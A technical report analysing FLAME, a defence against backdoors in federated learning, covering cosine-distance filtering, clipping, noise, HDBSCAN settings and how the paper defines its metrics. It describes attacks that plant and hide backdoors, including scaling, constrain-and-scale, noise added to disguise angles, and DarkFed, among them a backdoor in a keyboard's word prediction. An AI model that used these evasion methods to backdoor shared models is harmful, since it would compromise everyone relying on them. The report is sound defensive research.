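# Density-based clustering of cosine distances in FLAME and related defences against federated backdoors

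## Federated learning, backdoors and the three steps of FLAME

FLAME is a defence against backdoors in federated learning, in which many parties train one machine-learning model without sharing their data. Each party, called a client, might be a phone, a hospital or a home network. It trains a model on its own data and sends that model to a central server, which combines the clients' models into one. Because the server cannot see how a client did its training, a dishonest client can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the attacker knows how to trigger. When the server combines the models, FLAME discards those that point in an unusual direction, scales down unusually large changes, and adds a little random noise to the result.

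A team mostly from the Technical University of Darmstadt first posted the method in January 2021 as FLGUARD, then presented it as FLAME at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022. Some existing defences tried to detect bad models, and worked only when their assumptions about the attacker or the data held. Others added noise, which works against almost any attacker but also damages what the model has legitimately learned. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) also adds noise, but first applies two other steps so that less noise is needed. In one of the team's tests, on traffic from household devices, noise had to be ten times as strong to remove the backdoor without those two steps, and at that strength the model got barely half of its ordinary inputs right.

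### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They worked at Google and designed the method with phones in mind, since phones hold typed text and photographs that should not be collected.

The server holds a global model $G$, treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters. FLAME's word-prediction model has about 20 million. At the start of each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them $G$. Client $i$ trains it on its own data, usually for several passes, and sends back its local model $W_i$. The server then averages the local models parameter by parameter to produce $G$ for the next round.

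The difference $W_i - G$ is the client's update, the change its training made. Papers in this field, including FLAME, often also call the whole returned model an "update", which causes some confusion when discussing angles and lengths.

It isn't obvious that averaging neural networks should work. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged model performed badly if the two had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either original model. Federated learning always meets this condition because every client starts each round from $G$.

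How similar the local models are depends on how the training data is distributed among clients. If someone shuffled all the examples and dealt them to clients at random, the data would be independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every client draws from the same distribution. Data on real phones is non-IID. One person writes about football and another about tax law, so their models differ even when both are trained honestly. A defence that treats difference as evidence of an attack will therefore reject the models of some honest users with unusual habits.

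### Why every client gets the same weight

In the original algorithm, each client's weight in the average is its share of all the training examples. That makes statistical sense, but it lets a client gain influence by overstating how much data it has. Suppose ten clients have 1,000 examples each. If one of them claims 9,000, the claimed total is 18,000 and that client gets half the weight. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server cannot effectively check the claim, because federated learning is designed to keep the data from the server. They also designed an attack based on such false claims.

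Nguyen and colleagues therefore ignore declared sizes. Without any filtering, the aggregation rule in their paper is the plain mean over the $n$ clients of the round:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i$$

The drawback is that a client with a few hundred examples now moves the model as much as one with ten thousand. But weighting clients by their true sizes can be dangerous too. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, examined a skin-image dataset spread over six centres, one of which holds 53.4% of the training images. With size weights, that centre determined the output of a weighted median even when nobody was attacking. When it did attack, rules that depend on size weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 points of accuracy to the attack itself, compared with 2.3 to 3.8 points for rules that count every centre once. Malkani's attacks aimed to wreck the model rather than plant a backdoor,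 and the tests did not include FLAME. The lesson about weights still applies, because FLAME relies on most clients being honest, and an honest majority protects very little if a minority can hold most of the weight.

### What a backdoor is and who plants it

A backdoored model gives an output of the attacker's choosing on certain inputs, the trigger set, and behaves normally on everything else. If $f(G,x)$ is the clean model's output on input $x$, $G'$ the backdoored model, $I$ the trigger set and $c'$ the attacker's output, then the attacker wants

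$$f(G',x) = \begin{cases} c' & x \in I \\ f(G,x) & x \notin I \end{cases}$$

*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), a related defence by several of the researchers behind FLAME, describes a backdoor that makes a phone keyboard suggest "delicious" whenever someone types "pasta from astoria tastes". If the phrase contained a brand name, the attacker would get free advertising. A more serious backdoor, in an intrusion detector, might let the traffic of one family of malware pass as harmless.

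The condition in the second line of the formula makes backdoors hard to find. If an attacker merely ruins the model, anyone who tests it will see the accuracy fall. A backdoored model passes the same test, and the server doesn't know which trigger to try.

Planting the backdoor can be as simple as slipping mislabelled examples into a client's training data. An attacker with full control of the client can also tamper with the training and with the finished model. The crudest trick is scaling. If 20 of 100 clients all submit the same malicious update, the average contains only a fifth of it, so the attacker multiplies the update by five before sending it. (In general the factor is $n/k$ for $k$ malicious clients.) A subtler attack, constrain-and-scale, changes what the malicious client trains for. Rieger and colleagues write its objective as

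$$L' = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong answers, counting the attacker's chosen backdoor output as correct, and $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ penalises distance from the global model. The attacker chooses $\alpha$, and a low value hides the attack better but usually weakens the backdoor.

Nguyen and colleagues assume a strong attacker. It fully controls $k$ of the $n$ clients, including their data, their training and whatever they send, and it knows exactly how the server aggregates models and which defences are running. It can estimate what an honest model looks like by training one. It can't control the server or the honest clients, and $k$ must be smaller than $n/2$. They call the malicious fraction $k/n$ the poisoned model rate.

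That last condition applies to the clients in each round, not to the whole population, and small rounds are more likely to break it by chance. If 30% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, the chance that five or more are malicious is about 15%, so the assumption would fail in roughly one round in seven. With fifty clients per round, the chance that at least half are malicious falls to about 0.2%.

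### Three kinds of backdoored model

A model's list of numbers is a vector, with a direction and a length. Nguyen and colleagues sort backdoored models into three types by how their vectors compare with those of honest models, and FLAME has a separate countermeasure for each type.

Filtering is meant to remove backdoored models that point in a very different direction from honest clients' models. A client produces such a model by training hard on the backdoor, with a lot of poisoned data or many passes over it, which also makes the backdoor strong. The server measures the angle between every pair of models and runs a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, to find a densely packed group containing more than half the clients. It then excludes every model outside that group from the average.

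Other models' updates point in roughly the right direction but are far too long because the attacker has scaled them up. A filter based on angles can't detect this, since scaling an update doesn't change its direction. The server therefore clips the updates, shortening any that exceed the median length for that round.

The remaining poisoned models resemble honest ones in both angle and length, because the attacker has held back during training or scaled the result down. The server cannot identify them, so FLAME includes them in the average and adds Gaussian noise to the averaged model. If the theory holds, this is enough noise to remove any trace of the backdoor they left.

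The filter is only part of FLAME's defence. Nguyen and colleagues say they designed it to remove only models with high attack impact, the ones at a large angle, and not every malicious model. One reason is that an attacker who controls both the angle and the length of a model can make it as hard to detect as they like, so no filter of this sort is guaranteed to catch every malicious model. The other is that a filter strict enough to catch more of them would also reject many honest clients, which would reduce accuracy. In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, about one in seven of the models that passed the filter was malicious, but the final global model still showed no backdoor.

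According to Nguyen and colleagues, Xu and colleagues published a claim in 2022 that an attack on graph neural networks could bypass FLAME, but had implemented only its clustering step. Xu and colleagues corrected the claim after the two groups talked.

Admitting malicious updates that resemble honest ones is safe only if the resemblance weakens the backdoor. Rieger and colleagues call this the adversary's dilemma. A model trained hard on the backdoor stands out and gets filtered, while one trained gently enough to blend in has little effect because honest models outnumber it in the average. This is a plausible but empirical assumption. If an attacker found a way to hide a strong backdoor in an ordinary-looking update, the defence would depend entirely on the noise.

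### How to score a defence

A good defence lowers backdoor accuracy (BA) and leaves main-task accuracy (MA) unchanged. BA, which many other papers call attack success rate, is the share of trigger inputs on which the global model gives the attacker's output. MA is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly.

BA and MA both need to be compared with a baseline. BA can be above zero in a model that nobody has attacked, because some ordinary mistakes match what the attacker wanted. A low MA may just mean that the task is hard. The word-prediction model in the FLAME tests is right 22.7% of the time with no attack and no defence.

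A second set of metrics describes the filter alone, but the FLAME paper defines them in an unusual way. A true positive (TP) is a malicious model that the filter rejects, and a false positive (FP) is an honest model that it rejects. A true negative (TN) is an honest model that it admits, and a false negative (FN) is a malicious model that it admits. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is usually TP/(TP+FN), the share of malicious models that the filter rejects. Nguyen and colleagues instead define "TPR" as TP/(TP+FP), the share of rejected models that are malicious, which is normally called precision. They define "TNR" as TN/(TN+FN), the share of admitted models that are honest, which is normally called negative predictive value. The true-negative rate is usually TN/(TN+FP), the share of honest models that the filter admits.

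*CrowdGuard* (2022) compares its own backdoor defence with FoolsGold, an older method that distrusts clients whose updates resemble each other. The test used 20 clients, 9 of them malicious. The published percentages correspond to FoolsGold rejecting all 9 malicious models and 10 of the 11 honest ones.

| Measure | Count | Value | Label in the FLAME paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (true-positive rate) | 9 of 9 | 100% | – |
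| True-negative rate | 1 of 11 | 9.1% | – |
| Precision | 9 of 19 | 47.4% | "TPR" |
| Negative predictive value | 1 of 1 | 100% | "TNR" |

By FLAME's formula, this filter has a perfect "TNR", although it rejected nearly every honest client. The global model in that test had an MA of 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

The numbers in the FLAME paper mostly follow its printed formulas. One experiment with 40 malicious clients out of 100 has a "TPR" of 95.2%, which matches 40 out of 42 but no whole number of models out of 40. There is at least one error, in a round where exactly half the clients were malicious. The paper reports that FLAME admitted every model and gives a "TNR" of 100%, but the printed formula gives 50%.

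From here on, this report calls FLAME's "TPR" precision and its "TNR" negative predictive value, because that is what the paper's formulas calculate. On the Reddit word-prediction data, the filter has a "TPR" of 22.2% and a "TNR" of 100%. By the paper's formulas, this means that it admitted no attackers, but nearly four in five of the models it rejected were honest. Under the usual definitions, the same figures would mean that it missed most of the attackers and kept every honest client.

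## What cosine distance measures between two clients

FLAME's filter reduces each pair of clients to a single number, the cosine distance between their vectors. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the two clients' updates, the distance is

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two clients' updates. To compute the cosine, the server multiplies the two updates parameter by parameter, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the updates' lengths. The distance is 0 for updates in the same direction, 1 for updates at right angles and 2 for updates in opposite directions. In a round with 100 clients, the server computes 4,950 distances, one for each pair.

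Suppose an attacker multiplies its update by a positive number $\gamma$. Then

$$\frac{(\gamma u_i) \cdot u_j}{\|\gamma u_i\|\,\|u_j\|} = \frac{\gamma\,(u_i \cdot u_j)}{\gamma\,\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

and $\gamma$ cancels. Nguyen and colleagues name this as the advantage of the metric. Scaling up an attack therefore neither hides it from the filter nor exposes it.

### Whole models or updates

The cancellation works only if the vectors are updates, meaning differences from the global model $G$. The FLAME paper is inconsistent about whether they are. Its text describes angles between "model updates", but its formula and the pseudocode that computes the distances use the whole local models $W_i$. This could be loose notation, but the same pseudocode explicitly subtracts $G$ a few lines later, for clipping.

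The cosine distance between two clients' updates can differ greatly from the distance between their whole models. Suppose the global model is $G = (100, 0)$ and two clients have updates $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The updates point in opposite directions, so their distance is 2. The whole models are $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$, which point in almost the same direction, so their distance is only about 0.0002.

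HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, has no trouble with small numbers as such. It has no preset distance threshold and works with how close points are relative to one another, so dividing every distance by ten thousand would leave its groups unchanged. But switching to whole models doesn't divide every distance by the same amount:

| Updates of the two clients | Distance between updates | Distance between whole models |
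|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 | 0.0002 |
| (0, 5) and (0, −1) | 2 | 0.0018 |
| (0, 1) and (0, 5) | 0 | 0.0008 |

Between whole models, two updates in the same direction can be further apart than two in opposite directions. The reason is that when updates are short compared with $G$,

$$c(W_i, W_j) \approx \frac{\|v_i - v_j\|^2}{2\,\|G\|^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the part of client $i$'s update at right angles to $G$. This is a squared Euclidean (straight-line) distance with a constant underneath. It depends on how long the updates are, and it ignores any change along $G$ itself.

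With a filter on whole models, scaling an attack up would therefore expose it, along with any honest client whose update happens to be long, while scaling it down would hide it. If honest updates all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another and to $G$, the squared distance between any two of them is 2. A malicious update shrunk almost to nothing is at a squared distance of about 1 from each, so the attacker's model would look like the most typical one in the round.

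Rounding can also erase small cosine distances between whole models. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't separate values just below 1 that differ by less than about 0.00000006. If two updates are at right angles to each other and to $G$, and each is one ten-thousandth as long as $G$, the distance between the whole models is 0.00000001, which can round to zero. Nguyen and colleagues found that honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so a server that uses 32-bit arithmetic is more likely to lose these distances in late rounds.

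The best evidence that FLAME's designers meant updates is a later hardware version. *FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) implements FLAME's aggregation on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. It first subtracts the global model from every local model, then computes cosine distances between the differences. Rieger, Zeitouni and Sadeghi worked on both FLAME and *FLAIRS*. Given this and the scale-invariance claim, updates are the more plausible reading.

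Third-party code may not compare the same vectors as the original FLAME defence. Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.clippedclustering*, from a public library of federated-learning defences, implements a related filter that compares updates but groups them with a different clustering algorithm. The README for zhmzm/FLAME, an unofficial GitHub version of the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, lists a fall in backdoor accuracy from 70.2% to 3.33% on IID CIFAR-10 data, but doesn't specify which vectors the clustering step compares. They can't be inferred from this result, since clipping and noise also lower backdoor accuracy.

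The same confusion also appears outside FLAME. *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a client's "gradient" as its local model minus the global model, but then computes the client's cosine from the whole local model. Two published tests of "cosine distance" may therefore measure different quantities, and anyone comparing them needs to check the code.

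### Why honest updates can be nearly at right angles

In a model with millions of parameters, almost any two unrelated vectors are roughly at right angles. The cosine between two independent random directions in $p$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{p}$. For FLAME's CIFAR-10 model, which has about 2.7 million parameters, the standard deviation is about 0.0006.

Honest updates aren't unrelated, since every client starts from $G$ and trains on the same task. A simple model treats each update as a shared part plus a part specific to the client, with all these parts at right angles to one another. If the client's own part is $r$ times as long as the shared part, the cosine between two honest updates is

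$$\frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

When $r = 0.5$, the cosine is 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. When $r = 3$, the cosine is 0.1 and the distance is 0.9, so two honest clients' updates are nearly at right angles even though both improve the model. Non-IID data raises $r$ because more of what each client learns is specific to its own data.

Training progress can also raise $r$. Once the global model has nearly stopped changing, the average update must be close to zero, but each client's update may still shift the model to fit its own data. If $n$ updates of equal length sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is $-1/(n-1)$, or about −0.05 for 20 clients.

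Real updates can vary much more than this. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, measured the cosines in a round with 16 honest clients and 4 malicious ones. One pair of honest clients had a cosine of −0.54 and another 0.77, which are distances of 1.54 and 0.23. Wan and colleagues picked these pairs to make a point, so they show how far apart honest clients can be, not how far apart they usually are. Uneven data can produce opposed updates. For example, a client whose photographs are nearly all cats pushes the model towards answering "cat", while a client with no cats pushes it away from that answer.

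The malicious clients in that round ran 3DFed, an attack that adds a specially designed noise pattern to each malicious update so that the updates don't resemble one another. Their cosine similarities to one another and to honest clients were around −0.08. The malicious clients therefore had lower cosine distances to the honest clients than some honest clients had to each other.

An attacker can easily get such values by adding random noise, because noise in a very high dimension is nearly at right angles to any given vector. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of this attack on a model that detects intrusions in household-device traffic. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.034 changed the malicious models' cosine distances without weakening their backdoor much. FLAME as a whole still kept backdoor accuracy at 0%, but the test shows that an attacker can adjust the angle and the backdoor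 somewhat independently.

### What the distances leave out

Together, the cosine distances between all pairs of clients determine the directions of their updates relative to one another, up to a rotation or reflection of the whole arrangement. For 100 clients with 2.7 million parameters each, the server reduces 270 million numbers to 4,950 distances. These distances don't show how long the updates were or which parameters changed.

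Three clients with updates $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ are all at cosine distance 1 from one another. If the third parameter affects only a backdoor, these distances don't show which client changed it.

Large differences between honest clients can also hide a small malicious change. If an attacker trains an ordinary update and adds a perpendicular backdoor component 0.3 times as long, the cosine between the original and altered updates is $1/\sqrt{1.09}$, about 0.96, so the cosine distance between them is only about 0.04. Honest clients were 0.9 apart in the example with $r = 3$. The adversary's dilemma depends on whether such a small component still has any effect after averaging, which cannot be determined from angles.

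Wan and colleagues' main objection to existing filters is that lengths and angles are only loosely related to whether a model contains a backdoor, so an attacker can copy the values that honest clients produce and keep the backdoor. They cite DarkFed, an attack that adds a term to the malicious client's training objective to bring its cosine with honest updates close to the cosine between honest updates. FLAME's designers concede that an attacker can control the angle, but they disagree with Wan and colleagues about how much of the backdoor survives when the attacker does so.

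### Does the metric fail in high dimension?

Critics of distance-based filters often appeal to the "curse of dimensionality", the tendency of distances to become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. Huang and colleagues give the mathematical version. If $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ are the distances from the origin to the farthest and nearest of a set of points, then under certain conditions on how the points are distributed

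$$\frac{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}{D_{\min}} \to 0$$

as the dimension increases. The nearest point is then hardly nearer than the farthest. Huang and colleagues use this against Euclidean distance, and argue for adding Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each parameter. The gap between farthest and nearest grows with the square root of the dimension for Manhattan distance, but tends to a constant for Euclidean distance. They don't extend the argument to cosine distance.

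Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated* that high dimension makes cosine distance less reliable. Their defence, CLIP-Fed, therefore compresses the models with principal component analysis (PCA) before running HDBSCAN. They give no measurement to support the claim. Standard PCA also subtracts the average model first, which removes the shared $G$ from whole models, so any benefit might come partly from that subtraction rather than from the lower dimension.

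For two vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so a problem that affects one can also affect the other. If client updates were independent random directions in 2.7 million dimensions, nearly all their cosine distances would fall within 0.002 of 1, and a clustering algorithm could group them only by random variation.

But client updates must vary along far fewer directions than the model has parameters, since cosines of −0.54 and 0.77 would be almost impossible between independent random directions in a space that large. High dimension can even make real agreement easier to detect. When chance alone produces cosines of about 0.0006, a real agreement of only 0.01 is about 16 standard deviations from zero. High dimension alone is therefore a weak reason to distrust cosine distance. Large, structured differences between honest clients are a better reason,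 and they would be a problem in a small model too.

Huang and colleagues also tested each metric alone on CIFAR-10. With cosine distance alone, backdoor accuracy was 2.22% under an attack that scales up its updates, 30.00% under projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps the malicious model close to the global one, and 66.84% under a version of PGD that plants the backdoor on rare inputs. The last two figures are worse than the 14.44% and 55.10% measured with no defence. Combining cosine, Euclidean and Manhattan distance reduced the three figures to 0.56%, 0.56% and 3.06%.

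Those results are weaker evidence about FLAME's metric than they seem, because Huang and colleagues measured the angle between each whole local model and the global model, not the angle between pairs of updates. By the approximation above, when updates are short, that angle mostly reflects the length of the update's component perpendicular to $G$. Their cosine is therefore nearly a second measure of update length, which PGD is designed to keep small. The test is good evidence against relying on that cosine alone, but it does not show how well pairwise angles between updates would have worked.

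### Does the order of the parameters matter?

Wan and colleagues raise a different objection, that cosine distance is sensitive to the order of a vector's elements. Their defence scores every neuron by how strongly it might respond to a trigger, then joins the top 5% of scores from each layer into one list per client. It compares these lists instead of raw parameters. Order matters here because two backdoored models may both have unusually high scores but in different places.

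Cosine distance can place two backdoored models closer to an honest model than to each other. In one example, the backdoored models have scores $(1,2,3,4,5)$ and $(5,5,3,2,2)$, and the honest model has scores $(1,1,1,1,1)$. The cosine distance between the backdoored models is 0.31, but their distances to the honest model are only 0.10 and 0.07. Wan and colleagues instead use Wasserstein distance, which for two lists of equal length is the average absolute difference between their sorted values. By this measure, the backdoored models are 0.40 apart, and their distances to the honest model are 2.00 and 2.40.

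This criticism is fair for their scores but doesn't apply to FLAME. Reordering every client's parameters in the same way leaves all the cosine distances unchanged, while reordering only one client's parameters changes them. It should, because all clients start the round from the same $G$, so a given position in the vector refers to the same connection in every client's network. Shuffling one client's weights would generally produce a network that behaves quite differently, but a distance that ignored order would be zero between the two.

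## How HDBSCAN selects one majority cluster

Once the server has a distance for every pair of clients, it must decide whether to accept each client. FLAME does this with HDBSCAN, a general-purpose clustering algorithm with many features, most of which have little effect at the settings Nguyen and colleagues chose. At those settings, the standard software works roughly by joining clients together, starting with the closest pair, and stopping as soon as one group contains more than half of them. Clients outside that group are outliers.

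### From DBSCAN to HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN grew out of DBSCAN, which requires the user to choose a distance $\varepsilon$ and a count $m$. A point is a core point if at least $m$ points, including itself, lie within $\varepsilon$ of it. Two core points belong to the same cluster if they lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other or are linked by a chain of core points, each within $\varepsilon$ of the next. Campello, Moulavi and Sander (2013), in *Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates*, start from a slightly stricter version called DBSCAN*, in which every point that isn't a core point is an outlier.

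In federated learning, $\varepsilon$ is hard to choose because the distance between honest clients depends on how varied their data is. In the simple model of honest updates described earlier, clients could be 0.2 or 0.9 apart. A threshold of 0.3 would group clients that are 0.2 apart, but it would make every client an outlier if they were 0.9 apart.

Campello and colleagues avoid the choice by computing the clusters for every $\varepsilon$ at once. They first give each point a core distance, which is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, with the point itself as the first. This is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which it becomes a core point. They then replace the distance between two points with the mutual reachability distance,

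$$d_{\text{reach}}(i,j) = \max\{d_{\text{core}}(i),\ d_{\text{core}}(j),\ d(i,j)\}$$

which is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which both are core points and lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. A point in a sparse region has a large core distance, so this step moves it further from everyone, even its nearest neighbours.

HDBSCAN then builds a minimum spanning tree. If every pair of points has a link as long as their mutual reachability distance, the tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. For 100 clients, it keeps 99 of the 4,950 links. These are enough because two core points are in the same cluster at threshold $\varepsilon$ exactly when no link on the tree path between them is longer than $\varepsilon$. Deleting the links from longest to shortest therefore reproduces DBSCAN* at every threshold. The successive splits form a hierarchy,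 and a user can read the clusters for any one threshold from it, as hdbscan's *Getting More Information About a Clustering* demonstrates.

Most of these breaks are trivial, with a single point leaving a large group. HDBSCAN removes them from the hierarchy by requiring a minimum cluster size. If a break leaves one piece that is large enough, the cluster has shrunk, and the points that left it are outliers from that threshold down. If it leaves two such pieces, the cluster has split into two new clusters. If no piece is large enough, the cluster has disappeared. The resulting hierarchy, called the condensed tree, branches only where a cluster splits in two.

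The last step chooses clusters from the condensed tree by their stability. Density here means $1/\varepsilon$, so a stricter threshold corresponds to a higher density. A cluster $C$ scores

$$S(C) = \sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\min}(x,C)} - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}(C)}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_{\max}(C)$ is the threshold at which the cluster first appears and $\varepsilon_{\min}(x,C)$ is the one at which point $x$ leaves it. A cluster that appears at 0.5 and holds ten points until it breaks up at 0.25 has a stability of $10 \times (4-2) = 20$. The algorithm works upwards from the smallest clusters. It keeps a parent cluster unless the best selection of clusters beneath it has a higher total stability.

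Campello and colleagues exclude the root, the cluster that starts with all the points, from this selection. This is reasonable for someone exploring a dataset, who learns little from a single cluster, but it is awkward for FLAME, which needs one majority cluster.

### Why the hierarchy is single linkage

Nguyen and colleagues set the neighbour count $m$, called `min_samples` in the software, to 1. Campello and colleagues count a point as its own first neighbour, so with $m = 1$ its core distance is zero.

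Implementations can differ on whether `min_samples` counts the point itself. FLAME's appendix follows the Python library that McInnes and colleagues (2017) describe in *hdbscan*. According to the library's *API Reference*, `min_samples` includes the point itself. But in *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_*, by McInnes, Astels and Healy, the tree-based neighbour searches request `min_samples` + 1 points. The search finds the point itself first, so a setting of 1 gives the distance to the nearest other client.

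The discrepancy doesn't matter for FLAME. A client's nearest neighbour can't be further away than any other client $j$, so

$$d_{\text{core}}(i) = \min_{k \neq i} d(i,k) \le d(i,j)$$

and the same is true of $j$'s core distance. The largest of the three numbers in the mutual reachability formula is then always $d(i,j)$, the plain cosine distance. Under either way of counting, FLAME's setting switches off the adjustment for sparse regions.

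With `min_samples` at 1, HDBSCAN clusters points by single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. hdbscan's introduction to the algorithm compares it to robust single linkage, a variant designed to cope better with stray points, but this setting removes that protection.

Single linkage considers only the closest pair of points at each merge, so it can join very different clients through a chain of intermediates. Suppose seven updates lie in a plane, each turned 20 degrees from the previous one. Neighbours are at a cosine distance of about 0.06, but the first and last updates are 120 degrees apart, at a distance of 1.5. Single linkage still puts all seven in one group at a threshold of about 0.06, even though the average distance over all pairs is much larger.

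Chaining can be useful when honest clients have varied data, because a client with an unusual update can join the majority cluster through another client whose update lies between its own and the rest, but a malicious client can join the same way.

### Why there is at most one cluster

The other setting is a minimum cluster size of $n/2+1$. Two clusters of that size would need $n+2$ clients, so they can't both exist.

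Nguyen and colleagues chose this size for attacks with several groups of malicious clients, such as one group that plants a backdoor and another that sends random models to confuse the defence. In their illustration, HDBSCAN with a smaller minimum size finds three clusters, and the server would have to decide which to trust. At FLAME's minimum size, the two smaller groups no longer count as clusters, so HDBSCAN labels all their members as outliers. The filter doesn't require the number of backdoors as an input.

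If $n$ is odd, $n/2+1$ isn't a whole number, but the library's documentation lists the minimum size as an integer. For seven clients the formula gives 4.5, which can be rounded down to four, the smallest possible majority, or up to five.

This setting also prevents the condensed tree from branching, because a cluster splits only if both pieces reach the minimum size, and two pieces cannot both contain a majority of the clients. The tree's only cluster is the root, which loses clients as the threshold gets stricter and disappears once it no longer has a majority.

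### An example with seven clients

Suppose five honest clients, a to e, and two malicious ones, x and y, take part in a round with a minimum cluster size of four. The minimum spanning tree has six links, which create these groups as the threshold rises:

| Distance | Link | Group it creates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | x–y | x, y | 2 |
| 0.10 | a–b | a, b | 2 |
| 0.12 | b–c | a, b, c | 3 |
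| 0.15 | c–d | a, b, c, d | 4 |
| 0.30 | d–e | a, b, c, d, e | 5 |
| 0.50 | e–x | all seven | 7 |

The malicious pair is by far the tightest group, which is plausible if both clients train on the same backdoor. But two clients can't form a cluster when the minimum cluster size is four, however close they are, so HDBSCAN labels them outliers.

Client e is harder to place, although it is honest and nearer to the honest group than to x. The groups a–d, a–e and all seven each contain at least four clients, and the table alone doesn't determine which group the server should admit.

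### What the hdbscan library does

The library's `allow_single_cluster` parameter is off by default. In McInnes's published code, *hdbscan tree*, this setting removes the root from the list of possible clusters, as in the 2013 paper. FLAME's condensed tree contains only the root, so no cluster remains, the code labels all seven clients as outliers, and the server would have nothing to average.

According to hdbscan's parameter guide, the default exists because the selection method is biased towards the root. Scikit-learn's port of the algorithm has the same default, as Debian's *_tree.pyx* shows. FLAME's appendix gives the two numerical settings but doesn't mention this option. Since the filter admitted models in the FLAME experiments, FLAME's designers must have turned the option on or used code that works differently. Anyone reimplementing FLAME with the hdbscan library has to turn the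 option on.

Once `allow_single_cluster` is on, the root is the only candidate and wins automatically. One might expect the library to admit all seven clients, since all seven belong to the root. Instead, McInnes's labelling code compares the densities at which clients leave the cluster and keeps only those that stay until the highest density. The density at which a client leaves is one divided by the length of the link that breaks:

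| Clients | Link that breaks | Density at which they leave |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| e | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| a, b, c, d | 0.15 | 6.67 |

When the link at 0.15 breaks, the cluster splits into one piece with three clients and another with one. Neither piece reaches four clients, so the cluster disappears and all its members leave at the same time. These members, a, b, c and d, have the highest value, so the library admits them. It rejects e along with the attackers.

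In general, the library accepts the smallest group in the hierarchy that reaches the minimum size. Apart from ties, this is the first majority to form as the distance threshold rises. Plain DBSCAN with a neighbour count of 1 would find the same group at the lowest threshold that produces a majority. As a shortcut, FLAME's cryptographic version uses DBSCAN and searches for the threshold.

If the software had rounded the minimum size up to five, the first group to qualify would have been a–e, and the honest client would have been accepted. With 100 clients in a round, the minimum is already a whole number, and a difference of one client would matter little anyway. In small federations, such as a handful of hospitals, the rounding could determine whether a particular participant ever contributes.

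The library still computes a stability for the root (34 in this example), but it has nothing to compare it with, so only the order of the distances affects the result. Replacing cosine distances with angles, or with straight-line distances between updates scaled to length 1, would preserve that order and admit the same clients. Campello and colleagues assume a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and cosine distance does not. In the chain of seven updates, for example, two steps of 0.06 lead to a client at distance 0.23. This violation doesn't change which clients are admitted here, because angles obey the inequality and give the same result.

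### How many clients get in

Stopping at the first majority can exclude honest clients. Suppose 80 of 100 clients are honest and form one cloud with no gap between its centre and its edge. Single linkage joins them gradually, and the library stops once a cluster has at least 51. If 51 clients are together at a threshold of 0.100 and the other 29 honest ones would join at 0.101, all 29 become outliers because of a difference of 0.001, and the server would reject them even if nobody were attacking.

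The admitted group can also be much larger than the minimum, because the merge that creates a majority may join two large groups. Suppose 50 honest clients form one group and 50 malicious clients form another. Neither has the 51 members needed for a majority, so the first group that is large enough contains all 100 clients. That would explain why the filter admitted every model in the FLAME paper's case where exactly half the clients were malicious. With 51 honest clients and 49 malicious ones in two separate groups, the filter would admit exactly the honest ones, so in this example it doesn't gradually become less reliable as the malicious share approaches one half.

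Measurements in *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the first kind of outcome is common. The paper used FLAME as a baseline for its own defence, with ten clients fine-tuning a language model over 20 rounds. The minimum cluster size for ten clients is six, so the filter can reject at most four models in a round, or 80 over the run. Under the BadNets attack, it rejected 7.5% of malicious models and 60.83% of honest ones. With four malicious and six honest clients, that corresponds to 6 malicious and 73 honest models, or 79 of the 80 possible rejections. Under the other four attacks, the admitted group averaged between 6.2 and 6.4 clients.

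These averages are what one would expect from a filter that stops at the first majority. They come from a single model and task, and from Chen and colleagues' own setup of FLAME, so results may differ in other federations. But the number of rejected models doesn't measure the number of attackers. In the BadNets run, the filter rejected nearly as many models as it could, and 73 of the 79 it rejected were honest.

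### The stability rule in FLAME's appendix

FLAME's appendix describes a different last step from the library's. Nguyen and colleagues write that HDBSCAN treats every group of at least $n/2+1$ clients as a separate candidate, calculates each candidate's stability from its number of clients and the length of the link that completes it, and returns the candidate with "the most homogeneous density". They say they are following the library, but they give no formula for stability, and in the library these groups are stages of one shrinking cluster.

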